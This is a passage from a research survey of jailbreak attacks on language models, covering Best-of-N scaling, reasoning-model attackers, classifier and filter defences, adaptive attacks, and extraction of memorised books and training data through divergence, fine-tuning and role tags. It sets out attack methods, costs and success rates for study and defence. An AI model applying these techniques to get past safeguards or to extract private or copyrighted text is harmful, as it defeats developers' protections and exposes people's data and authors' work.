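The formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of success on each try and N is the number of tries, gives a very different curve. To match 41.19% at 100 tries, p must be about 0.53%.

| Attempts | Measured | Power law | Independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.5% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
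| 100 | 41.2% | 41.2% (fitted) | 41.2% (fitted) |
| 1,000 | 62.7% | 62.5% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 78.0% | 78.0% (fitted) | over 99.9% |

Under the power law, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR), where ASR is the attack success rate. If the law held that far, reaching a 90% ASR would take over 200,000 attempts.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the success rate does not follow a clean power law and that the apparent power law comes from averaging over requests of unequal difficulty. As with CAISI's hijacking tasks, the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain, so the average rises more slowly than the independent-tries formula predicts.

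*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that requests varied widely in difficulty under a related attack that changes more than the surface of the request. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while a large share failed on all 100. The paper's statistical model therefore includes a share p₀ of requests that can never succeed, but it still fitted the data poorly.

These accounts imply different outcomes for persistent attackers. Under the power law, the success rate rises towards 100% with more attempts, and Hughes and colleagues thought their method might eventually jailbreak any request. If a share p₀ of requests is impossible to jailbreak, the success rate levels off at 1 − p₀. A hundred failures are not enough to tell an impossible request from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so the power law is safer for short-range forecasts. Hughes and colleagues used it to predict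 the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 attempts from data up to 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

Combining methods reduces the number of attempts an attack needs. By itself, a prompt with 100 harmful examples worked on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Added to Best-of-N, it reached the same 74% success rate as Best-of-N alone, with 28 times fewer attempts. *AB jailbreaking* has an attacker model write several versions of a request and then optimises a suffix for them. On five open models with 7 billion weights each, at least one version worked for 93% of requests, although only 55.7% of the individual versions worked.

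### Conversations and reasoning attackers

Other attacks spread the harmful request over several turns. Some divide it into parts that look harmless separately. Others, such as Crescendo, open with innocent questions and gradually move towards the harmful subject. Unlike in PAIR, the target reads the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so each message has to go only slightly further than what the target has already written.

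Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested whether reasoning models could carry out such conversations unaided. They used DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B as attackers against nine targets. The attacker's system prompt contained one of 70 harmful goals, advice on persuasion and instructions for handling refusals. Simply telling the attacker to jailbreak the target was not enough. Each conversation began with a greeting and ran for ten turns.

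GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 acted as judges, scoring every reply from 0 to 5 for harm. Only a 5 counted as a jailbreak, and the judges were told to reserve it for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers scored 100 replies themselves, and their scores closely matched the judges' average. However, the judges agreed only moderately with each other on exact scores, and nobody could confirm that all the harmful instructions were accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target in the study.

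The paper gives these rates for seven of the targets. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver's 2025 preprint supplies the confidence intervals.

| Target | Requests with a top harm score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% | 0.8–9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% | 23.0–44.5% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% | 24.3–46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% | 49.7–72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 59.9–80.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% | 59.9–80.7% |
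| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.00% | 80.8–95.1% |

Each figure is the share of the 70 requests that got at least one top-scoring reply from that target, with any of the four attackers. The paper's headline rate of 97.14% is looser still, since it counts the 68 requests that succeeded at least once across all 36 pairings of attacker and target. The share of individual replies that got the top score was far lower, at 7.89% even for cybercrime, the category with the most successes.

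The conversations made a difference. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, no target gave top-scoring replies to more than 4.28% of them. The evidence that the attackers' reasoning was responsible is weaker. As an attacker, DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first, got only four top-scoring replies out of 900, and Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that reasoning was essential. But this control used one model and a small subset of the requests. Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, also did badly. It succeeded on 12.86% of requests, against 90% for DeepSeek-R1, largely because it revealed its tactics to the target or began defending against the jailbreak it was meant to carry out.

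### What the searches cost

| Method | What the attacker needs | Attempts per request | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights and gradients | About 256,000 candidate suffixes | 1.8 hours on a data-centre GPU |
| PAIR | Replies and a judge | Up to 90 | 34 seconds and $0.03 per success on Vicuna |
| Many-shot | Room for a very long prompt | 1 | Hundreds of harmful examples |
| Best-of-N | Replies and a judge | 100 to 10,000 | $9 for 100 attempts on GPT-4o, $1,352 for 10,000 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
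| Reasoning attacker | A continuing conversation | 10 turns per attacker | Not reported |

A malicious user with an account can easily meet most of these requirements, and the main obstacle is that the operator may notice dozens of rejected requests. A third-party attacker is in a worse position because every method in the table except many-shot prompting depends on seeing how the model responded to the last attempt, and this attacker may see neither the replies nor the refusals. An attack that flatters the model over ten turns is also impossible if the agent reads a page only once.

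Such an attacker can search elsewhere, on an open model or on their own copy of the same product, and plant only the finished text. Searching on an open model depends on the prompt also working on the victim's model. In Chao and colleagues' tests, PAIR prompts found on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 27% of the time, compared with 4% for GCG suffixes, probably because prompts that make sense to a reader exploit weaknesses common to many models. With their own copy of the product, the attacker can make as many attempts as the account allows, but a Best-of-N prompt that worked there once may well fail on the victim's agent. The attacker learns that the planted text worked if it makes the agent send them an email, but may learn nothing from a failed attempt.

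## How jailbreaks are measured and how well chat defences hold

Many early jailbreak studies counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. This inflated their reported success rates, because a reply can avoid refusing and still be useless to the attacker.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much phrase matching can overstate an attack's success. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, with the same 50 harmful requests for each. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by phrase matching, but only 2.7% of the time when another model graded how specific and convincing the replies were. Of 50 Vicuna replies the team reviewed, 31 just translated the request back into English.

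### Grading how useful a reply is

The grading rules in that experiment come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They built it because they distrusted published success rates. One paper had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies.

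Their benchmark has 313 requests in six categories, such as violence, disinformation and non-violent crime. All have checkable answers, and the major models refused them when asked plainly. An evaluator model reads each request and reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

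where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a reply does not refuse, but the evaluator rates it 2 for specificity and 3 for being convincing. These become 0.25 and 0.5, so the score is 0.375. Phrase matching would give the same reply full marks.

To check the StrongREJECT evaluator, five people rated 1,361 replies, and the team took the median rating as the truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated replies by 0.484 on average, compared with 0.012 for StrongREJECT. Phrase matching's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank less effective attacks higher. StrongREJECT's ranking had a correlation of 0.846.

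Souly and colleagues scored 37 jailbreaks, and only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. But an attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best reply to each request would have averaged 0.95, so the low scores for individual jailbreaks did not mean the model was safe.

Many jailbreaks score badly because they make the model less capable. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, where they could check the answers, and then jailbroke the models. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. But the loss varies between attacks, so an attacker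 can keep looking for methods that do less damage. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that one jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another cut it only to 49%.

Graded judges still disagree with each other. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, persuasion-based attacks succeeded 52.7% of the time under the StrongREJECT rules and 6.7% under a classifier trained on human preferences. The team had no human labels for individual replies, so it could not determine which judge was wrong. *Jailbreaking LLMs*, a survey of work from 2022 to 2025, puts the agreement of automated judges at 70% to 93%, depending on how researchers set them up. Hong and colleagues found that results for identical replies also changed when they gave the judge a different description of the forbidden behaviour.

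Repeated attempts give a lenient judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, without a jailbreak. Every request succeeded at least once when judged by phrase matching, and half did under the StrongREJECT rules, even though the model refused all 50 when each was sent once.

### What a jailbreak adds to a search engine

Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes replies easy to check and safe to publish, but a perfect score may show only that the jailbreak saved the attacker up to an hour of work. The same objection applies to many jailbreak studies, since a jailbreak adds little danger if a search engine offers the same information.

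Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reply that the concern grows as models become more capable in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) fields. They worry about non-experts using a model to complete complex processes they could not otherwise manage. These users need reliable answers, because they cannot spot errors, and detailed help with nearly every step. The team therefore focuses on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a domain.

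Partial success may not be enough for an attacker who needs detailed answers on every step of a process. If the chance of a detailed answer is 60% at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use the same 60% in their own illustrative model, based on their most successful tester. They acknowledge that real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult. An attacker may also already know some of the steps.

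The objection therefore holds for much of what the benchmarks measure, but it weakens as models become able to guide people through work they could not piece together from public sources. A success rate does not measure that ability, so researchers have to test it separately, on a model with its safeguards removed.

### Classifiers on the input and output

Safety training alone gives weak protection against someone who knows the existing jailbreaks. In an automated test on chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues found that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its trained refusals blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts. Some developers therefore add classifiers, which are separate models that check the conversation. An input classifier reads the prompt and can block it before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the reply.

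Anthropic trains its classifiers from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. A model without safety training writes example requests and replies for each rule, and the developers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaks. They fine-tune language models on the results, along with harmless text to limit wrongful refusals. After each token of a reply, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply.

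To test its prototype classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack them and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours between them (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten CBRN questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When Anthropic required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no participant answered more than six, even with all their reports combined. Many of the higher-scoring replies earned points for their length, so the grading was easier to exploit than the classifiers.

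The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then built a version that needed less compute and refused less often, and it cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. This version covered only chemical weapons, and the human testers never attacked it. The 2025 paper's two headline results therefore come from different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human testing without a universal jailbreak, and the later version added only 0.38 percentage points of refusals.

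The successor that Cunningham and colleagues describe reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes the probability of harm from the activations a of the protected model:

p = σ(w · a + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model computes its activations anyway. It passes the most suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

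| Anthropic system | Attack results | Refusals on live traffic | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44% | Higher than the next version |
| Chemical-weapons version, 2025 | Under 5% success for automated attacks | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% of the cost of running the model |
| Successor, 2026 | One high-risk jailbreak in about 1,736 hours | 0.05% | 3.5% of the cost of the earlier type of classifier |

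The successor system's savings in computing are large and easy to measure, but its gain in security is less certain. Anthropic's testers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the earlier type of system and one in 198,000 on the successor. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The one on the successor took 30 hours to find, and nobody got answers to all eight questions.

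Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the like-for-like improvement is much smaller. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier type of system for their own tests, it refused 0.073% of traffic.

All these figures are self-reported, and the bounty programme did not attract every capable attacker. Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort. Paid participants had found none that got the same version to answer all the questions.

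### Attacks on a whole deployment

Most jailbreak studies test the model alone, although a company may also filter prompts and replies. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran ten published attacks on seven models and measured how often each of six filters missed both the prompt and the reply.

The filters caught many attacks that had worked on the model. TAP, a relative of PAIR that searches through branching versions of a prompt, got harmful replies from GPT-4 Turbo on 66% of requests. OpenAI's moderation filter missed 38% of the TAP attempts, LlamaGuard missed 21%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, missed 1%. The multi-turn attack Crescendo succeeded on 32% of requests to the model, and the same filters missed 22%, 4% and 1% of its attempts, respectively. The model may have refused some of the attempts that the filters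 missed, so the share of attempts that got a harmful reply past both may be lower than these miss rates.

Xin and colleagues also paired their 417 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, such as a question about the history of bombs. LlamaGuard wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless requests and o3 flagged 14%. PromptGuard, which had some of the best detection rates in the study, flagged all of them. These rates would probably be lower on everyday traffic, which contains fewer sensitive topics. o3 was the strongest practical filter but also the most expensive, at about one cent per conversation, and it took over 250 times as long as LlamaGuard.

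The results support the study's claim that earlier work overestimated how well these attacks would work against a filtered product. They do not show that the filters would stop a determined attacker, because the team ran the published attacks without adapting them to the filters.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attack it thought most likely to defeat each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

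The automated attacks followed the same loop as other prompt searches, but with far more computing power and with feedback from the defence. One version retrained the attacker model after each round, one made new prompts from the most successful ones, and one used gradients. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the judge.

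| Defence | How it works | Threat tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text or repeats the user's request | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
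| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters text with a separate detector | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Runs a hidden check on the input | Prompt injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time to compare its actions | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

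Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

Only two of the 12 defences were for jailbreaks. The team tested the filters on prompt injection, so the study is not direct evidence about classifiers for harmful chat, and Constitutional Classifiers were not among the 12. The automated search also had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not have, and the team was testing whether a defence could be broken at all, regardless of the resources needed.

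A success rate from a fixed set of attacks is therefore best read as a minimum for what a skilled attacker could achieve, provided that the judge counts only useful replies. A low rate is stronger evidence for a defence if the attackers knew how it worked, could change their methods and had many attempts. Evaluations must also report the rate of wrongful refusals, since a filter that blocks everything stops every attack. Anthropic's bounty programme is better evidence than the filter tests by Xin and colleagues, because its participants knew the system's design and could adapt to it. Even so, later discoveries by outside experts show how much the programme's result depended on who took part.

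### Current results for chat models

Outside testers increasingly report how much time or money a universal jailbreak takes, since some attack nearly always works. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested for a December 2025 report. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold improvement.

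Protection varies by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a summary of the institute's work, Davies (2025), the head of its red team, reports that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Classifiers that cover only a few dangerous subjects, as Anthropic's do, could produce such a gap. General capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to engineering investment.

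In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. Its testers also continued to jailbreak models by hand. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. An attacker with a better method than those FAR.AI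 tried might succeed for less.

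## Extracting memorised training data from aligned models

Training-data extraction targets passages that a model memorised during training. The harm depends on the passage, which could be a copyrighted novel, a company's internal document or somebody's phone number.

### How researchers measure memorisation

The standard test uses a 100-token passage from the training data. The tester prompts the model with the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and checks whether it produces the next 50 (the suffix) exactly. Fifty tokens are about 38 words (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*). An exact match this long is so unlikely by chance that researchers accept it as evidence of memorisation.

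This test measures discoverable memorisation, which is what a tester can find when they already have the text. Extractable memorisation is what an attacker can recover without access to the training data. Estimates of extractable memorisation depend heavily on the attack, so a low estimate may only mean that the attack was poor. Discoverable memorisation is usually closer to what the model has memorised, though a different prompt might still recover more.

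In the simplest version of the test, the software always picks the most probable token, so each passage either passes or fails. Hayes and colleagues introduced a probabilistic version in 2024. On an open model, a tester can multiply the probabilities of the suffix tokens to get q, the chance that random sampling produces the whole suffix. The chance of seeing the suffix at least once in n samples is then 1 − (1 − q)^n, so with q = 1% an attacker needs 69 samples for an even chance. This formula for repeated attempts suits extraction better than jailbreaks, because repeated samples from one prompt are independent and q applies to a single passage.

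The two versions of the test can give different results. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 suffix tokens a probability of 99% each, but gives the remaining one 40% and a wrong token 45%. Software that always picks the most probable token will pick the wrong one there, so the passage fails the simple test. Random sampling produces the whole suffix with probability 0.4 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 24%, so at least one of ten samples will contain it 94% of the time.

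The early results come from models without safety training. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from OpenAI's GPT-2 and confirmed about 600 passages by hand. In 2023, they reported that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and prompt length. Each repetition adjusts the weights to make the same sequence more likely, and a longer prompt leaves fewer plausible continuations.

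### Why chat models looked safe

The prefix test is easy to run on a model that has only been pre-trained. A chat model receives the prefix inside a user's message, and it has learned to reply to messages instead of continuing them. Developers may also train it to refuse requests for training data.

Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, measured the difference this makes. (The study on adaptive attacks is separate, though some researchers worked on both.) They first took nine open models without safety training and prompted them with five-token snippets from Wikipedia until each had produced a billion tokens. Each model's output contained between 109,000 and 2.9 million distinct memorised passages. The larger of two Pythia models repeated more than the smaller one, but Falcon, with 40 billion weights, repeated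 less than either. Size is a poor guide to how much a model will repeat when models also differ in their training data.

Memorised passages made up only 0.02% of the tokens that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, generated from the same prompts. The figure was 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI had not trained for conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo might have memorised very little, or its chat training might have hidden what it had memorised.

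The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat a single word endlessly. The model did so several hundred times, then began producing unrelated text, a behaviour the researchers call divergence. Most of this text was nonsense, but some came straight from the training data. With $200 of queries, they recovered 27,171 distinct passages according to their results section, though their introduction gives the figure only as "more than 10,000". The longest passage ran to over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. More than 93% of the passages turned up only once, so most of the text that could be extracted was probably still undiscovered. The researchers estimated that a larger budget would have recovered far more.

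OpenAI has not published its training data, so the team checked the model's output against a 9-terabyte collection of web text merged from four public training datasets. They searched it using a suffix array, a sorted index in which a program can quickly look up any string. They counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared exactly in the collection. The count therefore leaves out near-exact copies and any text OpenAI used that the collection lacks.

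Pattern-matching software found phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 diverged replies, or 9.5%. The software makes mistakes, and many of the details it found may have been public, such as a company's contact number.

The divergence attack was much less effective on other models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 replies, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those replies were memorised, and the memorised tokens came from just 23 documents. The attack failed on GPT-4, and it no longer works on ChatGPT.

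Fine-tuning worked on more models. The researchers used OpenAI's public service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, each with the first few tokens of a text as the user's message and the whole text as the reply. This taught the model to complete text again, much as fine-tuning on obedient replies weakens refusals. Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $30 for GPT-4. The table shows how many of 1,000 replies to Wikipedia snippets contained a memorised passage, excluding passages from the fine-tuning examples.

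| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on web text | Fine-tuned on text extracted by divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

The version of Llama 2 without safety training scored 9.64%, so fine-tuning the chat version recovered only part of what the model had memorised.

Fine-tuning also let an attacker target a particular document. When Nasr and colleagues gave the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo the beginnings of passages they knew it had memorised, it produced the next 50 tokens exactly for over 75% of them. For excerpts from published books, which may or may not have been in the training data, the rate was 4%. Personal details appeared less often than with the divergence attack. In the main test, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced four phone numbers or email addresses across three replies.

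### Whole books from production models

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether commercial models would reproduce much longer texts. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

The researchers first gave the model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini and Grok complied. For Claude and GPT-4.1, the researchers made up to 10,000 attempts using Best-of-N, a jailbreak that resends a request with random changes. They counted an attempt as successful if a single run of matching words covered at least 60% of the next stretch of text.

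They then repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, it generated an end-of-book message, or the request budget ran out. They supplied none of the book's text after the opening, so any later text that matched the book came from the model.

An exact match is too strict a test for a whole book. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, its chance of producing 1,000 tokens without an error is about 0.004%. The team therefore used near-verbatim recall (nv-recall), a measure that allows small differences.

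1. A program finds the runs of words that the output and the book share, in the same order.
2. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards any result shorter than 100 words.
4. It adds up the matching words, m, without counting the gaps, and divides by the number of words in the book, |B|:

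nv-recall = m / |B|.

The measure excludes text that only resembles the book. GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and a pale figure coming out of the trees, but it scored 0% because its wording differed from the book's. The measure can miss copied passages if the model produces them in the wrong order.

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with the cost of the requests to continue.

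| Model | Jailbreak attempts | nv-recall | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced over 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the team had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was known to have memorised heavily. The first step failed on all four models for *The Duchess War*, one of the 13 books, and for a novel from July 2025, which the researchers included as a control because it came out too late to be in the training data.

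These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers picked different settings for each one to extract as much text as possible and mostly reported the best run. GPT-4.1's score also reflects refusals, not just memorisation, since it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals.

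### Fine-tuning and the dispute over five-word matches

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used prompts that described a book without quoting its opening. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages in an author's style, a plausible task for a writing assistant. They then had GPT-4o summarise excerpts from 81 books not in the fine-tuning data, and sampled 100 replies to each summary.

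Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, including some verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, was about as effective, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories was much less effective. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning a model on text from its pre-training data reactivates other text it memorised during pre-training.

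The headline claim is that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, as measured by book memorisation coverage. A word in the book counts as covered if it falls within a run of at least five words that matches part of any reply. Before counting, a program discards stretches of five or more words that also appear in the prompt.

Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this measure is invalid. Cooper co-wrote both production-model studies above and knows the field well, but also has a stake in which methods it accepts. Cooper's first objection is that five words are far too few. With about 300 excerpts in a book and 100 replies to each, the replies contain roughly 100 times as much text as the book, so five-word matches can easily occur by chance.

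Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports this objection. For authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, coverage averaged 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of the text, were in runs of 50 words or more. The share was far higher for a few famous books. With GPT-4o, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

Cooper also points out that the prompts may let a capable model produce a phrase from the book without having memorised it, because a summary supplies names, events and distinctive words in the right order. The program would miss this because it removes only exact five-word overlaps with the prompt.

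Liu and colleagues compared the models' output with unrelated books and found an average coverage of 11.1%, which is a reasonable estimate of how much text matches by coincidence. The comparison doesn't measure leakage from summaries, because the prompts didn't describe those books. They also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest match in the replies. This is good evidence that leakage doesn't explain the long matches, but most of the coverage comes from short ones.

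Cooper asks for a control that would repeat the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. Without it, the best indication is the test with machine-written stories. GPT-4o fine-tuned on these stories still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest verbatim run was only 18 words. Some of that 19.4% may be real memorisation, but a score at this level is weak evidence of it.

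Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine extraction, and they are enough to show that fine-tuning can make an aligned model reproduce books it memorised. An experiment with Llama 3.1 405B supports the same conclusion. Meta has published both the pre-trained and the aligned version, so the two can be compared. Coverage was 92.0% in the pre-trained model, 10.5–24.5% after alignment, and 49.7–80.3% after Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on Murakami. The exact percentages are open to the same objections, but the pre-trained model also produced runs of up to 2,680 words, which neither coincidence nor a summary can explain.

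### The bearing on copyright cases

Courts have begun to consider whether models contain copies of the books they were trained on. In two US rulings of June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, judges found that training on books can be fair use, an exception to copyright. Neither group of authors had shown that the model could output substantial parts of their work. A German court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that a model's outputs and the text encoded in its weights can both be infringing copies. OpenAI was appealing the ruling when Ahmed and colleagues published their results in January 2026.

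Their study provides the kind of evidence the US cases lacked, although a court might give less weight to copies obtained with a jailbreak. Cooper warns against treating memorisation, extraction and market substitution as one question. Market substitution means that people could use the output instead of buying the book. A near-complete novel from Claude might be a substitute, but at $120 it costs more than buying the book. The fragments in Liu and colleagues' study are harder to see as a substitute, because writing the prompts or putting the pieces in order would require already having the book. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o replies alone cost at least $11,500.

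### Data from later training

Companies also want to protect the examples they use to train models after pre-training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered such examples in *Extracting alignment data in open models* by exploiting role tags, which mark whose turn it is in a conversation. Developers usually introduce these tags only after pre-training, so a model has mostly seen them around this kind of data. When the researchers gave a model only the tag that opens a user's turn, it generated a user's question, and often an answer, that closely resembled a training example.

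They tested this on OLMo 2, whose developers had published all its training data. They generated 100,000 samples and looked for matches among the 939,000 examples from the first stage of its later training. They found almost no memorisation with a standard measure that counts differences in characters, but far more with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model computes to represent the meaning of a text. They estimate that character matching missed at least nine-tenths of the data their method could extract. In one case, the model reproduced a mathematics question and its solution but changed some of the multiple-choice options. The original and the model's version scored 0.70 for matching characters and 0.99 for similarity of meaning.

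This looser measure suits training examples, because a competitor can learn as much from a reworded question as from the original. Barbero and colleagues trained another model on extracted data, and it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. But a similar meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than a long exact match, because a model that has seen thousands of school mathematics problems could write a new one that resembles an old one. The measure would be useless for personal details, since a phone number with one wrong digit belongs to somebody else.

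The attack requires control over the role tags. People who run an open model have this, but users of closed services normally do not.

### What books can show about personal data

A famous novel differs from a private person's address mainly in how often it appears in the training data. People post, quote and copy popular books all over the web. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's number of ratings on the website Goodreads and its memorisation score. Ahmed and colleagues' best results also came from famous books. Some people who cite those results as evidence of a general privacy risk overlook this.

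Repetition in the training data may greatly affect how easily a passage can be extracted. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel estimated in 2022 that models generate a sequence that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. If a passage with ten copies had a 1% chance of appearing in a sample, an attacker would need 69 samples for an even chance of seeing it. If the estimate applied here, a passage with one copy would have a 0.001% chance, so the attacker would need about 69,000 samples and would also have to recognise the passage among the other output.

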